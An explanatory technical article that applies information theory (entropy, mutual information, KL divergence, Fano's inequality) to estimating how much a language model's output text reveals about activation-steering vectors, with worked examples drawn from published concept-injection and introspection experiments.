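# Measuring how much a language model's text reveals about activation steering

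## How steering works and what a bit of information means

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes without retraining it or rewording its prompt. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally (its activations). Researchers mostly use steering to control a model's output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, for example, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector that made a model bring up weddings almost regardless of the prompt.

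When a steering vector changes the probabilities of words, the words the model produces are evidence about the vector. Information theory measures, in bits, how much someone who has only the text can learn from that evidence. This section explains how a vector inside a model affects its text and what a bit measures.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

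Suppose the next token can only be "meeting", with a logit of 2, or "wedding", with a logit of 0. Softmax gives "wedding" a probability of 12%. If steering raises that logit by 2, each word has a probability of 50%. Steering affects the text only through logit shifts like this one.

How the program draws each token also affects what the text reveals about steering. Most programs divide the logits by a setting called the temperature before the softmax. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used greedy decoding so that any difference between two outputs came from the steering alone. At temperature 1, the draw is random, so a steered and an unsteered model can write the same sentence, and one model can write two different sentences from the same prompt. The text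 then gives stronger or weaker evidence about the vector, depending on how much more likely that text is with the vector than without it.

A language model turns tokens into logits through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits.

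In GPT-2-XL, an older model that Turner and colleagues steered, the stream at each position is a vector of 1,600 numbers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so an experimenter can add another vector in the same way. Later layers receive only the sum, with nothing to mark which part came from outside the network. The addition also tends to persist, since Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it.

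### Building a vector and adding it

The simplest recipe needs two prompts. Turner and colleagues ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer each time, and subtracted the second record from the first. Much of what the two prompts have in common cancels, and the remainder points roughly from hate towards love. They then added this difference to the stream while the model processed some other prompt:

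h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen place, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model wrote an insult and the steered model wrote a declaration of love.

A vector made from one pair of prompts is noisy, because it also picks up any other differences between the two. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one for the behaviour they wanted and one for its opposite. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding their vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But a vector can be clearly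 labelled and still barely change the probabilities being measured. On the same kind of test, the average was 0.63 without the sycophancy vector and 0.60 with it.

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer where the vector is added. Turner and colleagues found that the wedding vector in GPT-2-XL had some effect when added at the first layer, the largest effect at layer 6, and less at later layers. At layer 6, more than 90% of the steered completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. A vector added late has few layers left to act on it, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* injected at layer 40, halfway through the network.

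Papers differ in which token positions they steer. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas *Steering Awareness* (2025) added its vector only at the prompt's last token.

Strength is the hardest of these settings to compare, because the effect of α depends on the lengths of v and h. Activation lengths vary with depth and between model families, so the same α can have a negligible effect at one layer and an overwhelming one at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore states strength as a fraction of the activation's length, so at 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation. *Steering Awareness* instead leaves each vector at the length the subtraction produced. A strength of 2 may therefore change activations by quite different amounts in two papers. Panickssery and colleagues also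 found that text quality fell at larger multipliers, which limits how much strength is practical.

Turner and colleagues recorded the log-probability that GPT-2-XL gave each token in 500 web documents (about 500,000 tokens), with and without the wedding vector. They then averaged the shift for each distinct token. Most of these shifts followed a roughly normal curve, but the tails were heavy, especially the upper one. The tokens that gained most were mainly about weddings. Those that lost most shifted less and had no obvious theme in common. A few words in a text are therefore likely to provide far more evidence of steering than the rest.

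Concept injection is steering with a vector that stands for a known concept, usually followed by a question to the model about its internal state. Lindsey (2025) made such vectors in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by recording the activations of Anthropic's Claude models on the prompt "Tell me about" plus a word, then subtracting the average over 100 other words. The strength has to be in a middle range, which Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) calls a "sweet spot", because models don't report weak injections, and very strong ones cause hallucinations or incoherent text.

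### Why the effect can outlast the vector

An experimenter can switch the vector off halfway through a conversation and still find its effects afterwards, because attention reuses what the model computed for earlier tokens. For each token, every attention layer computes a key, which helps set how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which is the content they receive. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. Software stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache, and reuses them for each new token.

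If the vector is added at layer 20 while the model processes the prompt, the residual stream at those positions changes from layer 20 upwards, and so do the keys and values that the higher layers compute from it. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe the effect as spreading vertically, through the later layers, and horizontally, into future tokens. Once the experimenter removes the vector, new tokens pass through an unaltered network, but they still attend to the altered keys and values in the cache.

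Steering can also affect later text through a second route, the words the model has already written. A steered model may open its answer with "Sorry", and an unsteered model with "Sorry" in its context will probably continue to refuse. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered for as little as one token, the last of the prompt, and generated the rest without steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. It could even influence the format of the final answer to a maths problem, after the model had written out its reasoning. Their experiments do not separate the effect carried by the cached states from the effect carried by the generated words.

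In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the cache from the effect of the words. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model, over a prewritten first exchange with a concept vector added at layers 21 to 42, then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The words were identical with and without the injection, so only the cache could carry a difference. When the prompt included a document explaining how earlier activations can reach later computation, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Without the document, the probabilities were 0.2% and 0.3%. The cache alone can therefore carry the effect of the injection, but how much of it reaches the output depends heavily on the prompt.

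### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before looking. For a variable X whose outcomes have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. Entropy increases with the number of equally likely possibilities. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, so anyone trying to identify it can learn at most log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits about which one it was.

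Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from seeing something else:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after seeing Y. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever way the coin fell. Before the call, the listener has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the listener can be 90% sure of the result, which leaves 0.47 bits. The call therefore gives the listener 0.53 bits of information, about half of what a friend who is never wrong would give. A friend who calls at random gives no information, while one who is always wrong gives the full bit, provided the listener knows that the friend is always wrong.

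The wedding vector makes a similar example. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch it on, and take the rates that Turner and colleagues found as exactly 90% and 2%. The bare fact that a completion does or does not contain a wedding word is then worth 0.69 bits about the toss. (They did not measure information; this is arithmetic on their rates.)

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

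D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is the average evidence for P over Q that each observation gives when P is the source. Let P be a loaded coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and Q a fair one. Each head counts log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits in favour of the loaded coin, and each tail counts 2.32 bits against it. The loaded coin lands heads nine times as often as tails, so tossing it gives an average of 0.53 bits per toss in favour of P. If the coin is fair, the average evidence for fairness is 0.74 bits per toss. Because the order of P and Q matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

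The figure 0.53 has appeared twice because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between what the listener believes after the call and what the listener believed before it. With steering, a strong vector can make the steered and unsteered distributions over long texts differ by hundreds of bits of KL divergence. But if the experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether to use that vector, the mutual information between the text and the toss is at most 1 bit.

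Much software computes log-probabilities with natural logarithms, which give values in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.443 bits. In the earlier example, raising the logit of "wedding" by 2 raised its log-odds against "meeting" by 2 nats, or 2.89 bits.

An experimenter randomly chooses whether to leave a model alone or add one of several vectors, and tells nobody. This choice is the hidden variable. The model then writes a text, and a reader, who may be a person or another program, sees the prompt and the text but never the activations. The text might contain a direct answer to a question about injected thoughts, a drift towards some topic, or just slightly more of certain digits in a list of numbers. Before reading, the reader's uncertainty is the entropy of the experimenter's choice. The quantity to measure is how much reading the text reduces that uncertainty.

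## Choosing the hidden variable: whether, which and how strongly

How much a text can reveal depends partly on what the experimenter decided to hide. If a fair coin decides whether the steering vector is on, the reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 different concepts into two large open models. If all 821 are equally likely, a reader who has to name the injected concept starts with 9.68 bits.

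### Defining text information

Let V be the hidden variable. It is 0 if the experimenter leaves the model alone, and otherwise a number from 1 to K for one of K vectors. The experimenter picks each value v with probability p(v), called the prior. After a prompt x, the model under intervention v writes the text y with probability p(y|x,v). The text information is

I(V;Y|x) = Σ p(v) D( p(y|x,v) ‖ p(y|x) )

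The sum runs over the values of V, D is the KL divergence, and p(y|x) is the average of p(y|x,v) over the prior. The formula compares each text's probability under the intervention used with its probability when the intervention is unknown. It gives zero only when each text is equally likely under every intervention. With several prompts, the experimenter averages the result over them.

The prior appears directly in the formula, and a text can reveal at most the prior's entropy. This entropy is 3.17 bits for nine equally likely concepts and at most 1 bit for a yes/no injection.

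How much a text reveals about steering depends on the prior as well as on the model's behavior. In the earlier example, a wedding word appears 90% of the time with the wedding vector on and 2% of the time with it off. If a fair coin toss decides whether the vector is on, checking for a wedding word gives the reader 0.69 bits. If the experimenter switches the vector on only once in 100 trials, the same check gives 0.04 bits, because the reader had only 0.08 bits of uncertainty to begin with. A reader who sees a wedding word should be 98% sure of steering in the coin-toss case and 31% sure when steering is that rare.

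Experiments often state one prior in the prompt and use another in practice. Lederman and Mahowald told their models that injections happen on half of the trials, but on Qwen3-235B, one of the two models, they ran 61,575 injected trials and 30 controls. With those proportions, the text could provide at most about 0.006 bits about whether a trial had an injection, since nearly all of them did. It is better to estimate the text probabilities separately for each condition and then weight them by a stated prior. One could also search for the prior that gives the most information. This maximum, called the channel capacity, doesn't depend on the proportions the experimenter used, but the prior that produces it may not match any experiment that was run.

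### Prompt, length and decoding

In the nine-concept experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, information about the injected concept ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits across 24 versions of the prompt. They recovered "death" 89% of the time with one version and 6% of the time with another. They measured this at layer 62 of 64 with the logit lens, which turns a layer's activations into word probabilities as if the model stopped there. The information generally dropped in the last two layers, so the digit the model would have written as its answer reveals less.

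Conditioning on the prompt excludes anything that the prompt gives away. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald wrote the model's first reply for it, replacing "Ok." with the name of the concept they were injecting, such as "Bread." With injections at layer 35 of Qwen, the model named the concept correctly 23.8% of the time, up from 6.1%. But a reader with that prompt already knows which concept was injected, if any, so the text information about the concept's identity is zero, however often the model names it.

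Longer texts can only help the reader. The information in a text is the sum of what each token adds, given the tokens before it:

I(V;Y₁…Yₙ|x) = Σ I(V;Yₜ|Y₁…Yₜ₋₁,x)

No term is negative, so a text never contains less information than its opening. Qwen's claims to detect an injection often began at the first token. Wrong guesses about the concept came about 12 words in, and correct ones after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for layer 35. Stopping the model after a dozen words will therefore miss most of the correct guesses. Length can also be a clue. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high strengths, while steering towards honesty left the length stable.

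Decoding settings can greatly change how much a token reveals about steering. In the earlier example, the token is either "meeting" (logit 2) or "wedding" (logit 0), and a fair coin decides whether to steer. If the vector raises the logit of "wedding" by 1, the token gives 0.03 bits at temperature 1 and nothing under greedy decoding, which picks "meeting" either way. If the vector raises it by 3, the token gives 0.30 bits at temperature 1 and the full bit under greedy decoding.

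Greedy decoding produces one fixed text for each value of V, so a single changed comma is enough to identify a vector if no other vector produces the same text. Many experiments fall between greedy decoding and unrestricted sampling. Lederman and Mahowald sampled at temperature 0.7 and allowed only the most likely tokens. With a cut-off like this, a word that would otherwise be weak evidence can prove that the vector was on, because some words pass the cut-off only when it is.

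### Presence and identity

Let B be 1 if the experimenter injects a vector and 0 otherwise. V determines B, so I(B,V;Y) is the same as I(V;Y), the text information. (Every term here is for a given prompt.) The rule that adds up information token by token also works for two parts of a hidden variable:

I(B,V;Y) = I(B;Y) + I(V;Y|B)

The last term is an average over the two values of B. When B is 0, V has only one possible value and there is nothing left to learn, which leaves

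I(B,V;Y) = I(B;Y) + P(B=1) I(V;Y|B=1)

I(B;Y) is the presence information and I(V;Y|B=1) is the identity information. If the experimenter injects nothing half the time and otherwise picks one of nine concepts with equal probability, the text can reveal at most 1 + ½ × 3.17 = 2.58 bits.

The results for Llama 3.1 405B, the other model that Lederman and Mahowald tested, show why it helps to separate the two. With injections at layer 30, the model claimed to detect something in 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. It made no such claim in 50 control trials. If a fair coin decides whether to inject and these rates are exact, the claim alone gives 0.18 bits of presence information. But 50 control trials without a false positive can't rule out a false-positive rate of 6%, which would lower the figure to 0.08 bits.

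Naming the concept gives more information than detecting steering. Getting 12.9% right among 821 concepts implies at least 0.70 bits of identity information, or 0.35 after weighting by P(B=1). (Both figures are calculated from the published rates, and the part after next in this section gives the inequality behind the second.) Naming gives more bits even though the model is right less often, because identity information could in principle reach 9.68 bits, while presence information can't exceed 1.

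Even when a model names the wrong concept, its answer can be good evidence that a concept was injected. Of Qwen's wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". If the unsteered model never claims to detect an apple, this answer shows that there was an injection but almost nothing about which concept was injected.

Presence and identity can also change separately. When Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen only while it read the prompt, detection rates hardly changed compared with steering throughout, but for injections at layers 50 to 90 the model mentioned the right concept less often. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' logit-lens readings, by contrast, identity information was highest with a prompt on which yes/no detection was at chance.

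### Strength and place as hidden variables

An experimenter who also varies the strength S has to decide whether the reader should know it. If S is part of what the reader must guess, it adds a third term:

I(V,S;Y|B=1) = I(V;Y|B=1) + I(S;Y|V,B=1)

Lederman and Mahowald used five strengths on Qwen. If those were equally likely, including strength in the hidden variable could add at most 2.32 bits when there is an injection. If strength varies but the experimenter isn't interested in it, they average the text probabilities over it. If strength is drawn independently of the concept, hiding it from the reader can lower but not raise the information the text gives about which concept was injected.

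The hidden variable can be anything the experimenter draws at random. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) hid the location of the injection. They showed the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations at one sentence's tokens, and took the model's most likely digit as its answer to which sentence it was. Half of the vectors stood for concepts and half pointed in random directions. Every vector was four times as long as a typical activation, but the model was right 89.6% of the time when they injected at layer 0 and 37.7% of the time at layer 6. Injections of equal strength relative to activation length can therefore have different effects.

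### A ceiling for every reader

Suppose a reader turns the text into a guess G. The data-processing inequality states that

I(V;G|x) ≤ I(V;Y|x)

A reader can't extract more evidence about V than the text contains, because the text is the reader's only source of information about V. The same ceiling applies to a person, a trained classifier and a program that knows the model's weights and every candidate vector. It fails only if the reader also receives something else that depends on V. For example, when the steered model rereads its own text, its activations or cache may still contain the vector, so its guesses can exceed the ceiling.

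A model's activations can also contain information that its text doesn't reveal. Rubin and colleagues used a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from OLMo's activations at an early stage of training, with 98.3% accuracy. The model's own answer was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance level.

Fano's inequality connects bits to accuracy. If a reader's guesses among K possibilities are wrong with probability e, then

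H(V|Y) ≤ H(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e, and it accounts for the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The other term accounts for the uncertainty about which remaining possibility is true if the guess is wrong.

Fano's inequality can convert the information in a text into an upper limit on a reader's accuracy. If a text held 1.05 bits about nine equally likely concepts, no reader could name the right one more than about 61% of the time. A particular reader may do much worse. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 1.05 bits at layer 62 when the prompt included the document about earlier activations, but drawing a digit from the model's probabilities in that setting would name the right concept only 30% of the time on average.

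Fano's inequality can also turn accuracy into a minimum amount of information. An accuracy of 89.6% in the sentence experiment means that the answers contained at least 2.38 of the possible 3.17 bits about the location. At 37.7%, the minimum is 0.35 bits. Accuracy at chance gives a minimum of zero, but the answers may still contain information, since consistently wrong answers can reveal V.

### Why the draw has to be random

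If one server generates all the steered texts and another, with slightly different numerical rounding, generates all the unsteered ones, a reader might tell the two sets apart even if the vector does nothing. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used a run with strength set to zero to check for such differences between software set-ups.

To rule out such differences in general, the experimenter assigns V at random for each trial and keeps the rest of the setup, including the server, the temperature and the random seed, independent of V. Any difference between the text probabilities is then an effect of the vector. The text information measures the whole effect, including both answers about injected thoughts and slight preferences for certain words.

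Discarding texts afterwards can undo this. Lederman and Mahowald calculated their detection rates only from answers that were coherent or that denied having an inner life, because garbled answers aren't evidence about introspection. This filter is reasonable for their question, but garbled text may be strong evidence of steering, so a measurement of text information has to include it. The steered texts that pass the filter may also be unusual in that the vector had little effect on them.

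### Four hard cases

A vector too weak to change any word under greedy decoding gives exactly zero text information there, but a small positive amount at temperature 1. In the two-word example, raising the logit of "wedding" by 0.1 moves its probability from 11.9% to 13.0%, which gives about 0.0002 bits. A thousand independent choices like that would together give about 0.17 bits, so a long text can reveal a vector that has no visible effect on any sentence.

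At the other extreme, a vector may be so strong that every concept produces the same gibberish. If a fair coin decides whether to inject, presence information is then one full bit and identity information is zero. In practice, text produced under an overpowering vector often still reveals the concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a strong "vegetables" vector made the model answer that fruits and vegetables were good for it, with no mention of injected thoughts. The model failed to introspect, but its answer contained plenty of identity information. Garbled text became common only at still higher strengths.

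Random directions have no names, so "which concept?" has no correct answer. Identity information is well defined if the experimenter numbers a fixed set of random vectors and the reader has to guess the number. Presence information doesn't require names. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with strong random vectors, and the words it offered, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. There were no false alarms in 100 controls, so if a fair coin toss decides whether to inject, the report alone gives about 0.05 bits about whether an injection took place. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, against 21.1 points for concept vectors of the same length. Neither experiment measured how much random vectors changed the rest of the text.

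Near-synonyms raise the ceiling without adding information. If four equally likely vectors form two pairs, with identical text probabilities within each pair, the ceiling is 2 bits but a reader can learn at most 1. Lederman and Mahowald's list includes both "camera" and "cameras", and both "phone" and "phones". Even if no text could separate the words in such a pair, each pair would reduce what a reader could learn by only about 0.002 bits in a list of 821. The reduction could be much larger in a short list.

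Vectors for different concepts can also be similar. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the average cosine similarity between pairs from 500 concept vectors was 0.03 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but the standard deviation was 0.28, so some pairs must have been far from perpendicular. Even concepts with unrelated meanings can be confused. In one of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' conditions, the readout usually labelled injections of "cats" and "bread" as "programming" or "truth".

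### Steering success and entropy measure something else

Researchers who use steering to control a model usually ask whether it worked. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.42 million steered texts from three small models, using 150 concepts and 50 prompts. An AI judge labelled each text as lacking the concept, including it in a coherent answer to the prompt, or being incoherent. The success rate rose and then fell as steering strength increased.

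Text information needn't follow that curve. In one of their examples of excessive steering, a vector meant to add emojis makes the answer break down into a long row of them. The judge counts this as a failure, but a reader could easily guess the vector. The reverse can happen when someone asks for a summary of an academic paper and steers towards a formal, academic tone. The answer would have that tone anyway, so the judge counts a success even if the text reveals nothing about the vector. Fan and colleagues left such cases out, which makes sense for a study of whether steering works, but an average of text information should include them.

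Other measures of steering quality use terms from information theory, so they are easier to confuse with text information. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts. They tracked the entropy of the next-token probabilities, expressed as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. They also converted the activations and the steering vector into word probabilities, and used KL divergence to measure whether steering brought the activations' probabilities closer to the vector's. Together with the steering strength, these signals predicted about half of the variation in the quality scores that two AI judges gave the texts (R² of 0.47 and 0.54).

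Entropy in this sense is uncertainty about the next word, whereas text information concerns uncertainty about V. Suppose one vector gives "bride" and "groom" a probability of one half each, and another does the same for "wave" and "tide". The next-word entropy is 1 bit either way, but a single word identifies which vector was used. Jafari and colleagues show two runs with nearly identical entropy curves but quality scores of 0.22 and 0.11. Their KL divergence separates those runs, but it compares activations with the words the vector promotes. Calculating text information requires the probability of the same text under every intervention the experimenter might have chosen.

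## Estimating the information from the model's own token probabilities

A language model can give the probability of any text, including text it didn't write. An experimenter can run the model over a prompt and a finished text and look up the probability it gives each token that comes next. Repeating this with each steering vector switched on in turn gives all the numbers needed to calculate text information.

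### Scoring a text under every candidate

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-probabilities add up:

log p(y|x,v) = Σ log p(yₜ|y₁…yₜ₋₁,x,v)

*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) uses this sum to search for a vector that makes a given sentence as likely as possible. To estimate how much a text reveals about the steering, the experimenter keeps the vectors fixed and compares the sum under each one. The sum should include the token that ends the text, since length can be a clue to the steering. If the program stopped the text at a maximum length, there is no such token.

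Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, A, B and C, and each word is drawn independently. Without steering, their probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Vector 1 changes them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and vector 2 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The text "B B A C" then has a log-probability of −6.67 bits under vector 1, −9.48 under vector 2 and −10.29 without steering. Its likelihood gap for vector 1 is the log-probability under vector 1 minus the log-probability without steering, or 3.61 bits. The gap is also the sum of the contributions from each word, which are 2.81 bits for each B, −2 for A and 0 for C.

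The algorithm for estimating text information has four steps:

1. Draw v from the prior and generate a text y with that intervention. Save the token numbers as well as the words, because the same words can often be split into tokens in several ways.
2. Run the model over the prompt and y again under each candidate v′, and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in y. If the prior allows for no injection, that counts as a candidate too.
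3. Compute the score s = log₂ p(y|x,v) − log₂ Σ p(v′) p(y|x,v′).
4. Repeat for many texts, and average the scores.

If the K candidates are equally likely, the second term in step 3 is the log of the text's average probability across them. The text "B B A C", written under vector 1 when both vectors were equally likely, scores 0.81 bits. It is seven times as likely under vector 1 as under vector 2, so a reader who knows all the probabilities should be 87.5% sure that it was written under vector 1.

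Step 3 has to average the probabilities and then take the log. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would give 0.842 bits per word in the three-word example, when the correct value is 0.365. The software still has to start from logs, because a text of 300 tokens may have a probability near 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, which a 32-bit number can't represent. The standard solution is to subtract the largest log-probability from all of them before exponentiating, and add it back after taking the log of the average.

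The experimenter can use the same scores to calculate presence and identity information separately. For identity, they use only the steered texts and leave "no vector" out of the sum. For presence, they average each text's probability over the vectors to get its probability given that some vector was on, then compare this with its unsteered probability. They do this for both steered and unsteered texts. To change the prior afterwards, they have to use the new prior both in the sum and when averaging scores across conditions.

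### The average likelihood gap is a different quantity

The average likelihood gap between the steered and unsteered models is different from text information and often much larger. Measuring the gap skips most of step 2, since each steered text is compared only with the unsteered model. This takes two passes per text, however many vectors there are. Published comparisons of a model's loss with steering on and off report essentially this gap.

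Suppose some vector is always on. Let p_v be the text distribution under vector v, p₀ the unsteered one, and m the mixture, which is the average of the p_v over the prior. For a text written under v, adding and subtracting log m(y) gives

log p_v(y) − log p₀(y) = [log p_v(y) − log m(y)] + [log m(y) − log p₀(y)]

Now average over vectors and the texts they produce. The first bracket averages to the mutual information between vector and text, by definition. The second bracket depends on the text alone, and texts produced by first drawing a vector follow the mixture m, so it averages to the KL divergence of m from p₀. The result is

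Σ p(v) D(p_v‖p₀) = I(V;Y) + D(m‖p₀)

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) derives this equation with an arbitrary distribution in place of p₀ and credits the resulting upper bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). The average gap therefore can't be lower than the identity information. The two are equal only if the mixture is the same as the unsteered distribution, in which case the text contains no presence information.

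The table below gives the numbers for a single word from the three-word example, with the two vectors equally likely. The last two columns are in bits and apply to a word written under vector 1.

| Word | No steering | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Mixture | Likelihood gap | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.81 | 0.81 |
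| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

The average gap, weighted by vector 1's probabilities, is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.7 × 2.81 = 1.565 bits, and by symmetry it is the same for vector 2. The identity scores average 0.7 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.365 bits. The remaining 1.200 bits are the mixture term, 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.1).

The mixture term measures how surprising steered text is under the unsteered model. It has no upper limit, so it isn't the presence information either. At even odds of an injection, the overall probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a word gives 0.278 bits of presence information. Adding half of the identity information brings the total text information to 0.461 bits.

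If vector 2 had the same effect as vector 1, the average gap would still be 1.565 bits, but the identity information would be zero. The difference between the two quantities also grows with the length of the text. A text of 100 independent words from the original example has an average gap of 156.5 bits, but at most 1 bit of identity information.

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) used a similar substitution in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* to estimate the mutual information between prompts and responses for hundreds of models. The exact calculation needs each response's average probability over all prompts, but they mostly used its probability after an empty prompt. For one Llama 3.1 model, their average over 10,000 prompt-response pairs was 97.3 nats, or about 140 bits. A response can give at most 13.3 bits of information about which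 of 10,000 equally likely prompts was used, so the 140 bits can't measure that information.

Oyama and colleagues checked the substitution on 26 models by comparing it with an estimate that averages each response's probability over ten randomly chosen other prompts. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.81 across models (0.69 by rank), though they say they don't expect the values themselves to agree. An empty prompt may therefore be good enough for ranking models. By analogy, the average likelihood gap might rank vectors by how strongly they affect text, but an experimenter who wants to report bits has to compute the mixture.

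### A steadier average from the same passes

Individual scores vary a lot. In the three-word example, the identity score is −2, 0 or 0.81 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.85 bits, so it takes about 7,200 words to reduce the standard error to 0.01 bits.

The scores from step 2 allow a better estimate at no extra cost. They give the posterior probability of every candidate for each text, and the experimenter can compute how far the text reduced the entropy of V from the prior's. If the prior is uniform, this means subtracting the entropy of the posterior from the entropy of the prior. A word B makes vector 1 87.5% likely, which leaves 0.544 of the original 1 bit, so B provides 0.456 bits. C also provides 0.456 bits and A provides none. The average is 0.365 bits as before, but the standard deviation drops to 0.18, and about 330 words are enough for the same precision. (For a prior that isn't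 uniform, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior works better than the difference in entropies, because it is never negative.)

This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given something already known. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) applies it to tokens. The plain estimate of a KL divergence averages the log-ratio of two models' probabilities over sampled texts. It is right on average but has high variance, and it can be negative, which a KL divergence never is. Amini and colleagues still sample the texts, but at each position they replace the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. They prove that this estimate is also right on average and never has higher variance. When they compared a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning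 it to write positive film reviews, the variance fell substantially.

The token-level method can estimate the average likelihood gap directly. It can also estimate text information if, at each position, the experimenter compares the true vector's next-token distribution with a mixture of the candidates' distributions, weighted by each candidate's posterior probability given the text so far. This requires the probabilities of the full vocabulary at each position, not just those of the tokens in the text.

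### When there are too many vectors to score

Lederman and Mahowald's 821 concepts are few enough to score one by one, though this takes some compute. But an experimenter who also varies the layer and strength may have hundreds of thousands of candidates, and random directions can't be listed exhaustively. The experimenter can instead estimate the average in step 3 from a random sample of vectors, but this introduces a bias, because the log of a noisy average is lower, on average, than the log of the true average.

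Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem in general in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*. An estimate that contains another estimate inside a log or other curved function is usually biased if the inner sample size is fixed, however many texts the experimenter averages over. To make the error approach zero, the experimenter therefore has to increase both the number of vectors per text and the number of texts. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) credits Ryan with showing, under some approximations, that the bias is inversely proportional to the number of vectors per text and the variance to the number of texts. Halving the typical error then takes twice as many vectors per text and four times as many texts, so eight times as much scoring.

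Two versions of the sampled average give bounds on either side of the true value. Let v₀ be the vector that produced the text, and draw L more vectors independently from the prior. The lower bound includes v₀ in the average:

I(V;Y) ≥ E log₂ [ p(y|v₀) / ((1/(L+1)) Σ p(y|vₗ)) ], with l from 0 to L

The upper bound leaves it out:

I(V;Y) ≤ E log₂ [ p(y|v₀) / ((1/L) Σ p(y|vₗ)) ], with l from 1 to L

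Poole and colleagues describe this pair of bounds for cases where the probabilities are known, and trace the lower one to a method for learning representations by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018). In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) developed both bounds for planning sequences of experiments that reveal as much as possible about an unknown quantity. They extended a lower bound from Foster and others (2020) and showed that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

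In the three-word example, the identity information is 0.365 bits. With one extra vector per text, the bounds are 0.183 and 0.842 bits. With nine, they are 0.332 and 0.405. (The same vector can come up more than once, since the draws are independent.)

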